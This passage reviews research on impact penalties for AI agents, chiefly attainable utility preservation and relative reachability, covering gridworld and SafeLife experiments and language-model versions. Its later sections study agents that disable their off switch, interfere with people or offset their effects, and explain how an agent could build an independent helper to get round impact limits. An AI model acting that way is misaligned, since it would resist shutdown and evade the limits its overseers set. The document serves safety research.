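Turner and colleagues treat reward design as an iterative process in which the designer writes a reward, sees what the agent does wrong, and corrects the reward. A robot that goes to the wrong place does little harm because the next version can go to the right one, but destroying expensive equipment makes the corrected reward harder to satisfy. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct reward, even though nobody has written it down yet.

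They argue that attainable values tend to rise and fall together. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and broken equipment interferes with every product it could have made. Turner gave two simpler cases on AXRP in 2021. An agent that dies can't achieve any of its goals, and one that becomes faster can probably achieve most of them better. If this holds generally, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will usually preserve its ability to pursue the correct one.

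The gridworld results fit this argument. Five random reward functions were enough to discourage side effects. If the values were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number before finding one that happened to work. Turner said on AXRP that when he wrote the paper, he had no formal explanation for why so few were enough.

A later result covers part of it. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove that an easily reversible change can't affect any goal much. If the agent can get from one state to another and back in at most $k$ steps each way, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the attainable utility of any goal differs between the two states by at most

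$$\frac{1 - \gamma^k}{1 - \gamma}$$

The largest possible value is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the change is at most a fraction $1 - \gamma^k$ of that value. For five steps, this is 2% with a discount factor of 0.996 and 14% with 0.97. The proof explains why the agent can move a crate around with only a small penalty. It doesn't guarantee a large penalty for an irreversible change, and the ten-vase calculation shows that the penalty can be tiny.

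### SafeLife: one auxiliary reward in a large world

Experiments in gridworlds with dozens of states couldn't show whether AUP would scale. In *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a 2020 blog post, Turner worried that serious environments might need exponentially more random rewards, or rewards chosen by hand. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley introduced a suitable test, but thought that both relative reachability and AUP needed more research before they could work there.

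SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid come alive or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. An agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells. Depending on the task, it earns reward for building gray patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns, which the designers want the agent to leave alone, but the reward doesn't depend on them. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end differ from those that would exist if the agent had never acted. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4.

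An agent could not learn a separate random number for each of billions of states, so the 2020 study had the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and used the resulting screens to train an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it. The autoencoder compressed each screen to a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how to obtain this reward, then 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty, while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The penalty started small because an agent that faces a heavy penalty too early does nothing.

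The researchers compared AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, and with a penalty on the distance between the current and starting states.

| Task | Side effects with AUP, relative to no penalty | Task reward with AUP, relative to no penalty | Distance penalty, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build gray patterns | 28% | higher | similarly few side effects, less reward |
| Build among more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
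| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same | far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

The distance penalty looks good in the first three tasks partly because it comes close to measuring the score. Little changes in those tasks without the agent, so distance from the starting state is mostly damage the agent has done. In the fourth task, new cells keep appearing, and the penalty counts those too. That failure comes at least partly from the starting-state baseline, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of AUP's advantage comes from its deviation measure.

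AUP's higher reward on two tasks is surprising, since a penalty should only make reward harder to earn. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty also guided the agent's learning. If so, some of AUP's benefit is unrelated to side effects.

Further tests on the first task exposed several weaknesses in AUP. Without a penalty, the agent earned a reward of 31.4 and had a side-effect score of 4.25. With AUP, the reward was 30.9 and the side-effect score was 2.19. Adding auxiliary rewards had helped in the gridworlds, but it worsened the results here, and the researchers had no explanation. With four auxiliary rewards, the reward fell to 9.6 and the side-effect score rose to 3.77. With eight, the agent earned almost nothing. Raising the final $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the reward to 12.1, and at 5 the agent stopped moving.

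The researchers trained and tested these agents on the same eight levels. When every episode used a new level, AUP reduced side effects by only about 22%, and it kept the full task reward only if the autoencoder used 16 numbers instead of one. Results also varied with the random choice of levels, according to the appendix of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*.

The auxiliary reward was "random" in that nobody chose it to protect green cells, but the autoencoder gave it a structure that the agent could learn. A version that skipped the autoencoder and used a random weighted sum of the shrunken screen reduced side effects by 48% in the task with yellow cells, but only slightly in the other tasks. The SafeLife results therefore show that one uninformative reward can be enough to reduce side effects, but they don't show that every random reward would work.

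### Does someone still have to say what matters?

Lindner and colleagues object that an impact penalty should distinguish harmful changes from harmless and helpful ones, which requires some notion of value. In their chemical plant example, the mass of the waste doesn't indicate whether it is toxic. With AUP, the designer can include such knowledge by choosing auxiliary rewards that reflect what people care about, but those rewards would have to be roughly right in every state the agent might reach. The difficulty of specifying such rewards is what led people to impact penalties in the first place.

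Turner and colleagues reply in the original AUP paper that preserving many goals takes less knowledge than stating the right one. The correct reward doesn't have to be among the auxiliary ones, and the agent never tries to maximize any of them. A badly chosen auxiliary reward may therefore make the agent too cautious or leave some damage unpenalized, but it doesn't make the agent pursue the wrong goal. Designers can also use whatever partial knowledge they have. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keeping the value functions it learned. In a more ambitious job, the agent would then incur penalties for breaking vases, making messes and damaging the equipment, even though nobody had listed those side effects.

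This is a good reply when harm to people also limits what the agent can do, as with a broken vase, which neither can use. But if the plant's controller releases toxic gas beyond the fence, it may still be able to do everything it could before, in which case its auxiliary values don't change. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, told Turner that a broken vase seems bad because its owner can't use it, not because the robot can't. Turner answered that the robot's abilities are much easier to specify than a person's. He added that if people can still correct the robot and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how much they can lose. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also criticizes AUP for protecting the agent's own options, and proposes a constraint based on harm to the people affected.

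Turner accepted part of this in a 2021 note added to his blog post. He still expected AUP to solve much of the side-effect problem for agents that physically handle nearby objects and are less capable than humans. He expected it to have trouble with distant effects and with agents that have no body, because those side effects may not change the agent's auxiliary values.

### Partial views and language models

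Most agents can't observe the full state of the world. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, adapts AUP to this case by using the agent's beliefs. Each auxiliary function $u_i$ scores states from 0 to 1. Let $m_i$ be the score the agent expects given its beliefs before it acts, and $m'_i$ the score it expects given its beliefs afterwards. With $k$ auxiliary functions, the penalty is

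$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lvert m'_i - m_i \rvert$$

Suppose a robot in a dark room thinks there is a 20% chance that a vase stands in its path. If $u_1$ is 1 when a whole vase stands there and 0 otherwise, the expected value of $u_1$ is 0.2. Walking straight ahead would reduce this value to 0 and add 0.2 to the sum.

Nayebi ranks low impact fourth of five objectives, below deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable and telling the truth, but above the task. The weights are far enough apart that no task reward can make up for a loss on a higher objective. This removes the need to tune $\lambda$, but also seems to remove the trade-off that allowed the cook to break eggs. The work is theoretical, but for language models Nayebi suggests measuring changes in the model's internal representations, and says that extending this from short chats to agents that work for hours will need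 richer data.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply the form of AUP to language-model agents. They replace the learned values with scores from evaluators, which can be smaller language models. If $q_i(s, a)$ is evaluator $i$'s score for an action and $a_0$ is a cautious baseline action, the penalty is

$$\Delta(s, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lvert q_i(s, a) - q_i(s, a_0) \rvert$$

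The agent picks the action with the highest value of $U(s, a) - \lambda_t \Delta(s, a)$, where $U$ is its own rating of the action. After each step, the weight changes according to the violation $\ell_t$ that the system observed, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target rate of violations and $\eta$ is the step size. With a target of 15% and a step size of 0.1, a full violation raises the weight by 0.085 and a clean step lowers it by 0.015. Overman and Bayati prove that the average violation rate is at or below the target in the long run. The proof assumes that the baseline action is always safe and that every other action has some penalty, so a large enough weight forces the agent back to the baseline.

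They tested this on a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a set of games with labels for unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games don't have a no-op action, so the baseline was the action with the fewest violations. Over ten runs of 100 steps, the violation rate was 21.5% without the penalty and 12.7% with the penalty set to a target of 15%. The average reward was 54.0 without the penalty and 55.5 with it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

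The absolute differences fit this setting poorly. Suppose all five evaluators give the baseline action a 6. An action that they all rate 9 has a penalty of 15, the same as one they all rate 3, so the agent is penalized for choosing an action with better ratings. The evaluators also score the action itself, not what the agent could still achieve afterwards, so the penalty reflects lost options only if an evaluator happens to take them into account. The designers also chose which values the evaluators score, so the experiment supports AUP's way of combining scores but not the idea that random goals can stand in for human values.

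Someone also has to choose the target rate. Turner said on AXRP that even if researchers could measure impact correctly, he expected competing companies to keep allowing their systems a little more of it.

If designers can specify exactly what an agent must not do, they can penalize it directly. *RLVP* (2026) trains language-model agents on system administration and customer service tasks and penalizes them for breaking rules, such as the rule that they must read a record before changing it. The agents broke no rules in nearly all episodes and still completed most of the tasks.

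## Penalizing losses only or every change: offsetting, interference and the off switch

Relative reachability and AUP also differ in their summary function $f$. Let $d$ be one difference in value, the baseline state's value minus the current state's. It is positive when the agent has lost some ability and negative when it has gained some. As first proposed, relative reachability uses the truncated function, $f(d) = \max(d, 0)$, which counts only losses as impact, while AUP uses the absolute function, $f(d) = |d|$, which also counts gains.

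The action in the earlier AUP example changed three values from 10, 6 and 4 to 10, 2 and 5. The differences are 0, 4 and −1, which add up to 4 with truncation and 5 with absolute values. The choice matters more when the agent prevents something. Suppose a room holds one vase and there is no discounting. While the vase is whole, the agent can reach both the whole and broken states, but once it breaks, the agent can reach only the broken state. An agent that breaks a vase that would have survived gets a relative reachability penalty of 1/2 with either function. An agent that saves a vase that would have broken gets a penalty of 0 with truncation and 1/2 with absolute values.

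In 2019, the researchers behind each measure tried other combinations of baseline, measure and summary function to see which part caused which behavior.

### Three baselines crossed with three measures

In the 2019 version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested 24 penalties, combining each of the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They ran the two reachability measures both with a discount factor of 0.99 and without discounting, but left out undiscounted attainable utility because the learned values did not converge. They ran the two value-difference measures, relative reachability and attainable utility, with both summary functions.

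Each agent learned for 10,000 episodes, exploring less over time and not at all in the last 1,000. For every penalty in every test, the researchers tried eight weights $\beta$ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best score. The score was 1 for the desired behavior and 0 for the unwanted behavior, averaged over 20 random seeds, and the agent never saw it.

This tuning makes the failures more convincing than the successes. A penalty that failed did so even at the best of eight weights. But the researchers chose the weight for each successful penalty using a score that counted the side effect, and a designer outside a test environment has no such score.

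In the table, an agent fails Sushi by taking the dish off the belt, Vase by putting the rescued vase back, and Box by pushing the box into the corner.

| Deviation measure | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | fails Box | fails Vase and Box | fails Box |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | fails Box | fails Box | fails Box |
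| Relative reachability, discounted, either function | fails Sushi | fails Vase | passes all |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, truncated | fails Sushi | passes all | passes all |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, absolute | fails Sushi | fails Vase | passes all |
| Attainable utility, discounted, truncated | fails Sushi | mixed on Vase | passes all |
| Attainable utility, discounted, absolute | fails Sushi | fails Vase | passes all |

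An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on Sushi, 0.98 on Vase and 0 on Box, so only Box tests whether a penalty prevents damage. Sushi and Vase mainly test whether a penalty causes bad behavior that the agent would otherwise have little reason for.

On Vase, the agent received a reward of 50 for the rescue and could earn nothing more in the episode. Moving did not reduce its reward, so any penalty for the intact vase, however small $\beta$ made it, gave the agent a reason to put the vase back. Discounting always produces such a penalty, because the vase soon breaks in the baseline and the agent would need time to reach that state. If it would need five steps, the state's reachability is $0.99^5$, or about 0.95, instead of 1. Absolute differences also penalize the rescue, because the rescue gives the agent access to states with an intact vase.

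Undiscounted relative reachability with truncation has neither problem. After rescuing the vase, the agent could still break it, so it hasn't lost access to any states, and the states it has gained don't count. A reversible rescue therefore brings no penalty to offset. But if the agent locked the vase in a safe that it could never open, the measure would penalize it for losing the states in which the vase is broken. The measure also ignores every other reversible change, such as a cupboard left open. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a designer who wants to penalize reversible changes as well needs the stepwise inaction baseline.

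Unreachability with the starting-state baseline passes Sushi for the wrong reason. The belt moves after every action, so the agent can never return to the starting state. The penalty is therefore 1 for every move, and because both routes to the goal take the same number of moves, it doesn't favor either one. If the agent could wind the belt back, eating the sushi might be the only irreversible event, and the same measure would give the agent a reason to prevent it.

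### The measure as a filter

The DeepMind team interprets these results to mean that the baseline creates the incentives to interfere and to offset, and the deviation measure can remove them. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to put the vase back whenever the measure penalizes the rescue. Undiscounted relative reachability with truncation removes that reason, but the absolute version does not. Similarly, with the starting-state baseline, the agent interferes when the measure is relative reachability but, in this one restaurant, not when it is unreachability.

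The Box failure is different because it occurs with every baseline. Unreachability gives both positions of the box the maximum penalty, so a better baseline can't help it distinguish them. The three columns are slightly weaker evidence than they appear, because nothing in Box moves by itself and the starting-state and inaction baselines are identical there.

Testing a baseline with only one deviation measure can be misleading. An agent may behave well because the measure happens to hide a fault in the baseline, and the fault may reappear when the designer changes the discount factor or the summary function.

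### Changing one part of AUP at a time

Turner and colleagues compared full AUP, which uses the stepwise inaction baseline, absolute differences and rollouts, with versions that each changed one part, with relative reachability, and with an agent that had no penalty. Each agent earned 1 for completing its task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 if it caused the side effect. The AUP agents used 30 random auxiliary reward functions. All agents except the model-free and unpenalized ones planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model.

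Of the five tests, Options resembles Box, Offset resembles Vase, and Interference resembles Sushi. In Damage, the agent must avoid bumping into a person pacing back and forth. In Correction, it must leave its off switch alone.

| Agent | Difference from full AUP | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | none | none |
| Starting-state AUP | starting-state baseline | Correction, Interference |
| Inaction AUP | inaction baseline | Offset |
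| Decrease AUP | truncated differences | Correction |
| Model-free AUP | no rollouts | Correction |
| Relative reachability | reachability, inaction baseline, truncated differences | Correction, Offset |
| Standard | no penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

The starting-state agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person, and the inaction agent put the rescued vase back. Both results agree with the DeepMind experiments, although a different group wrote the code.

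Relative reachability failed Offset and Correction. Its inaction baseline and truncation are enough to explain these failures, since AUP also failed Offset with that baseline and Correction with truncation. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and absolute differences, but did not run that version. Full AUP's perfect score is therefore evidence for its baseline, summary function and rollouts, but it doesn't show that attainable utility is better than reachability.

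### The off switch

In Correction, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables the off switch, and the agent can't reach its goal that quickly. The best outcome is for the agent to leave the switch alone and get no reward.

An agent that is off can't achieve any auxiliary goal, so in a baseline where it has shut down, its value for each of these goals is 0. Disabling the off switch raises these values. An absolute-difference penalty counts the whole increase as impact, but a truncated penalty counts only decreases, so the agent isn't penalized for keeping itself running.

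Turner and colleagues defend penalizing an agent even for becoming better able to pursue the right goal, because designers also have to be able to give it that goal. If a factory robot hides to avoid shutdown, it keeps all its abilities, but nobody can correct it. Penalizing absolute differences discourages the robot from hiding, but also from switching itself off when it would otherwise have stayed on.

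Krakovna and colleagues got the same result with the inaction baseline. Agents penalized with truncated relative reachability or truncated attainable utility disabled the off switch, while agents penalized with the absolute-difference versions did not. Agents penalized with unreachability also left the switch alone, presumably because disabling it would prevent them from reaching the baseline state, in which the agent is off.

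The groups got different results with the starting-state baseline. None of DeepMind's agents disabled the switch, but Turner's agent did. The penalty weight $\lambda$ may explain the difference. DeepMind tuned it for each test, and Turner's agent also left the switch alone when $\lambda$ was above 1. At those weights, however, the agent has no reason to reach the goal.

The result also depends on how a programmer represents shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues report that it does not hold in another gridworld where an interrupted agent gets stuck instead of having its episode end. They had no results for the stepwise baseline there because their method of computing rollouts assumes a deterministic environment, and this gridworld involves chance.

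Protecting the switch this way also penalizes the agent for avoiding accidents. Suppose a branch is about to fall and crush the agent. Stepping aside raises all its auxiliary values from 0, just as disabling the switch does. Absolute differences give both actions the same large penalty because they don't distinguish escaping an accident from escaping a person's decision to turn the agent off.

Penalizing absolute differences can also give an agent an incentive to interfere with how people respond to it. Suppose a robot clears snow from a path, and a neighbor then goes out and repairs a bridge, opening up new places to go. In the inaction baseline, the neighbor would have stayed home, so the new possibilities count as the robot's impact for as long as they last. The robot could reduce its penalty by stopping the neighbor. A truncated penalty would not create this incentive, because it counts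 only losses. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive once the path is clear, but a rollout still includes the repair when the robot decides whether to clear the path. Neither study tested this, because the people in these gridworlds don't respond to what the agent does.

### What a one-step comparison misses

Absolute differences weren't enough on their own, since model-free AUP used them and still disabled the switch. Turner and colleagues explain why with a single auxiliary reward function that gives 1 for every step the agent is on. If the agent disables the switch now, it can collect

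$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 250 with a discount factor of 0.996. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step. They put the value of waiting at $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 249. The difference is only 1. Compared with actually being shut down, which has a value of 0, the difference is 250.

AUP divides the penalty by the value of doing nothing (249) and multiplies it by $\lambda$ (0.67), so the one-step comparison lowers the agent's reward by less than 0.003. The comparison with shutdown lowers it by about 0.67. This is more than the agent's reward for finishing the task, which is 0.33 after subtracting the penalty for ending the episode.

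A rollout makes the second comparison because the agent in it keeps doing nothing after the first step, so the shutdown happens. In Turner's experiments, the length of the rollout made no difference as long as it covered the relevant event. A nine-step rollout would miss a shutdown planned for the tenth step.

Krakovna and colleagues avoid a fixed cutoff by averaging over the whole rollout. If $v_k$ is the value of one auxiliary goal, or the reachability of one state, after $k$ further steps of inaction, the average is

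$$(1-\gamma)\left(v_0 + \gamma v_1 + \gamma^2 v_2 + \dots\right)$$

If shutdown is $m$ steps away, most of the difference comes from the terms after step $m$, which have a total weight of $\gamma^m$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a shutdown 100 steps away still has about 37% of its full effect, and one 1,000 steps away has almost none.

Longer rollouts worsen the problem Lindner and colleagues raised, of judging an action without the actions that would follow it. A robot that steps into the road gets a penalty as if it would stand there until a car hit it, even if it would have reached the other side in three seconds. A very short rollout would miss the imaginary crash, but it might also miss a real shutdown.

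Judging a whole plan would let the robot land or finish crossing the road. But Naiff and Goel point out that comparing a plan with inaction over the same period amounts to using the inaction baseline for that period. The agent then has an incentive to offset within the plan again, and effects that appear after the plan ends can still go unpenalized.

### Building a second agent

In 2020, Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent could avoid some of these limits by creating another agent. According to Naiff and Goel's summary of his result, this lets an agent bypass a limit on gaining abilities but not a limit on losing them.

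Suppose a robot's task is to make widgets and its only auxiliary goal is to move boxes. It could move 10 boxes by evening. It then builds a much stronger robot that could move 1,000. If the second robot obeys the first, the first can get 1,000 boxes moved by giving an order. Its attainable utility has risen by 990, and a penalty on absolute differences covers the whole increase. If the second robot makes widgets and ignores all orders, the first can still move only 10 boxes, so there is no penalty even though a powerful machine is now working on the task.

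Now suppose the first robot has to give up its wheels to build the second. It can no longer move boxes, so it loses 10 no matter what the second robot can do. It could avoid this loss by making the second robot obedient, but only because it really could still get the boxes moved.

The asymmetry arises because relative reachability and attainable utility measure what one agent can do. An independent machine's abilities don't count as that agent's gains and can't make up for its losses. A measure based on features of the world, such as the number of boxes moved, doesn't have this loophole, because a moved box counts no matter which robot moved it.

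The second robot isn't completely free, because if it moved hundreds of boxes without being ordered to, the first robot's auxiliary value would rise and the penalty would return. Armstrong argues that a limit on being able to do something becomes a weaker limit on actually doing it. The first robot must also avoid a penalty during construction, which may require further restrictions on the second. Naiff and Goel call these restrictions loose, and add that an agent doesn't need to build a machine, since it could persuade a person to do its work instead.

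Truncation doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't limit gains. An agent can become more powerful without a helper. Naiff and Goel warn that a sufficiently powerful agent could do great damage and still satisfy a limit on losses, because it could keep all its own options open.

Krakovna suspected that the stepwise baseline was partly to blame. Once the second robot is running, the first can do nothing forever, and doing nothing never incurs a stepwise penalty. Without adequate rollouts, even a limit on losses can fail. An inaction rollout from the moment the second robot starts would include what that robot does next, so the comparison would be similar to using an inaction baseline from that point. Armstrong found that agents could mostly bypass limits on gains even with the inaction baseline, so changing the baseline only partly solves the problem.

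In reply, Turner proposed replacing the auxiliary goals with the task itself and penalizing the agent for becoming better able to achieve it. If the second robot makes a million widgets, the number the first robot can attain also rises, so the first robot should be penalized. Armstrong answered that the agent could arrange the construction so that each step of work looked no better than a pause. For example, the second robot could delay the first by one step if construction finished on time, which would cancel the advantage of not pausing. Turner's change also removes protection against ordinary side effects, because a robot can break any number of vases without affecting how many widgets it can make.

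*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead protects the switch directly. One auxiliary function is 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it doesn't. Disabling a switch that would certainly have worked lowers the value from 1 to 0 in a single step, so the agent gets the maximum penalty without a long rollout. Nayebi also requires any agent that the first one creates to obey shutdown commands, and proves a bound on the probability of safety violations that still holds when agents can create others. The bound depends on how accurately the agent has learned its objectives and how well it plans. The designer has to name the switch as something to protect, whereas full AUP protected it in Turner's test using only random goals.
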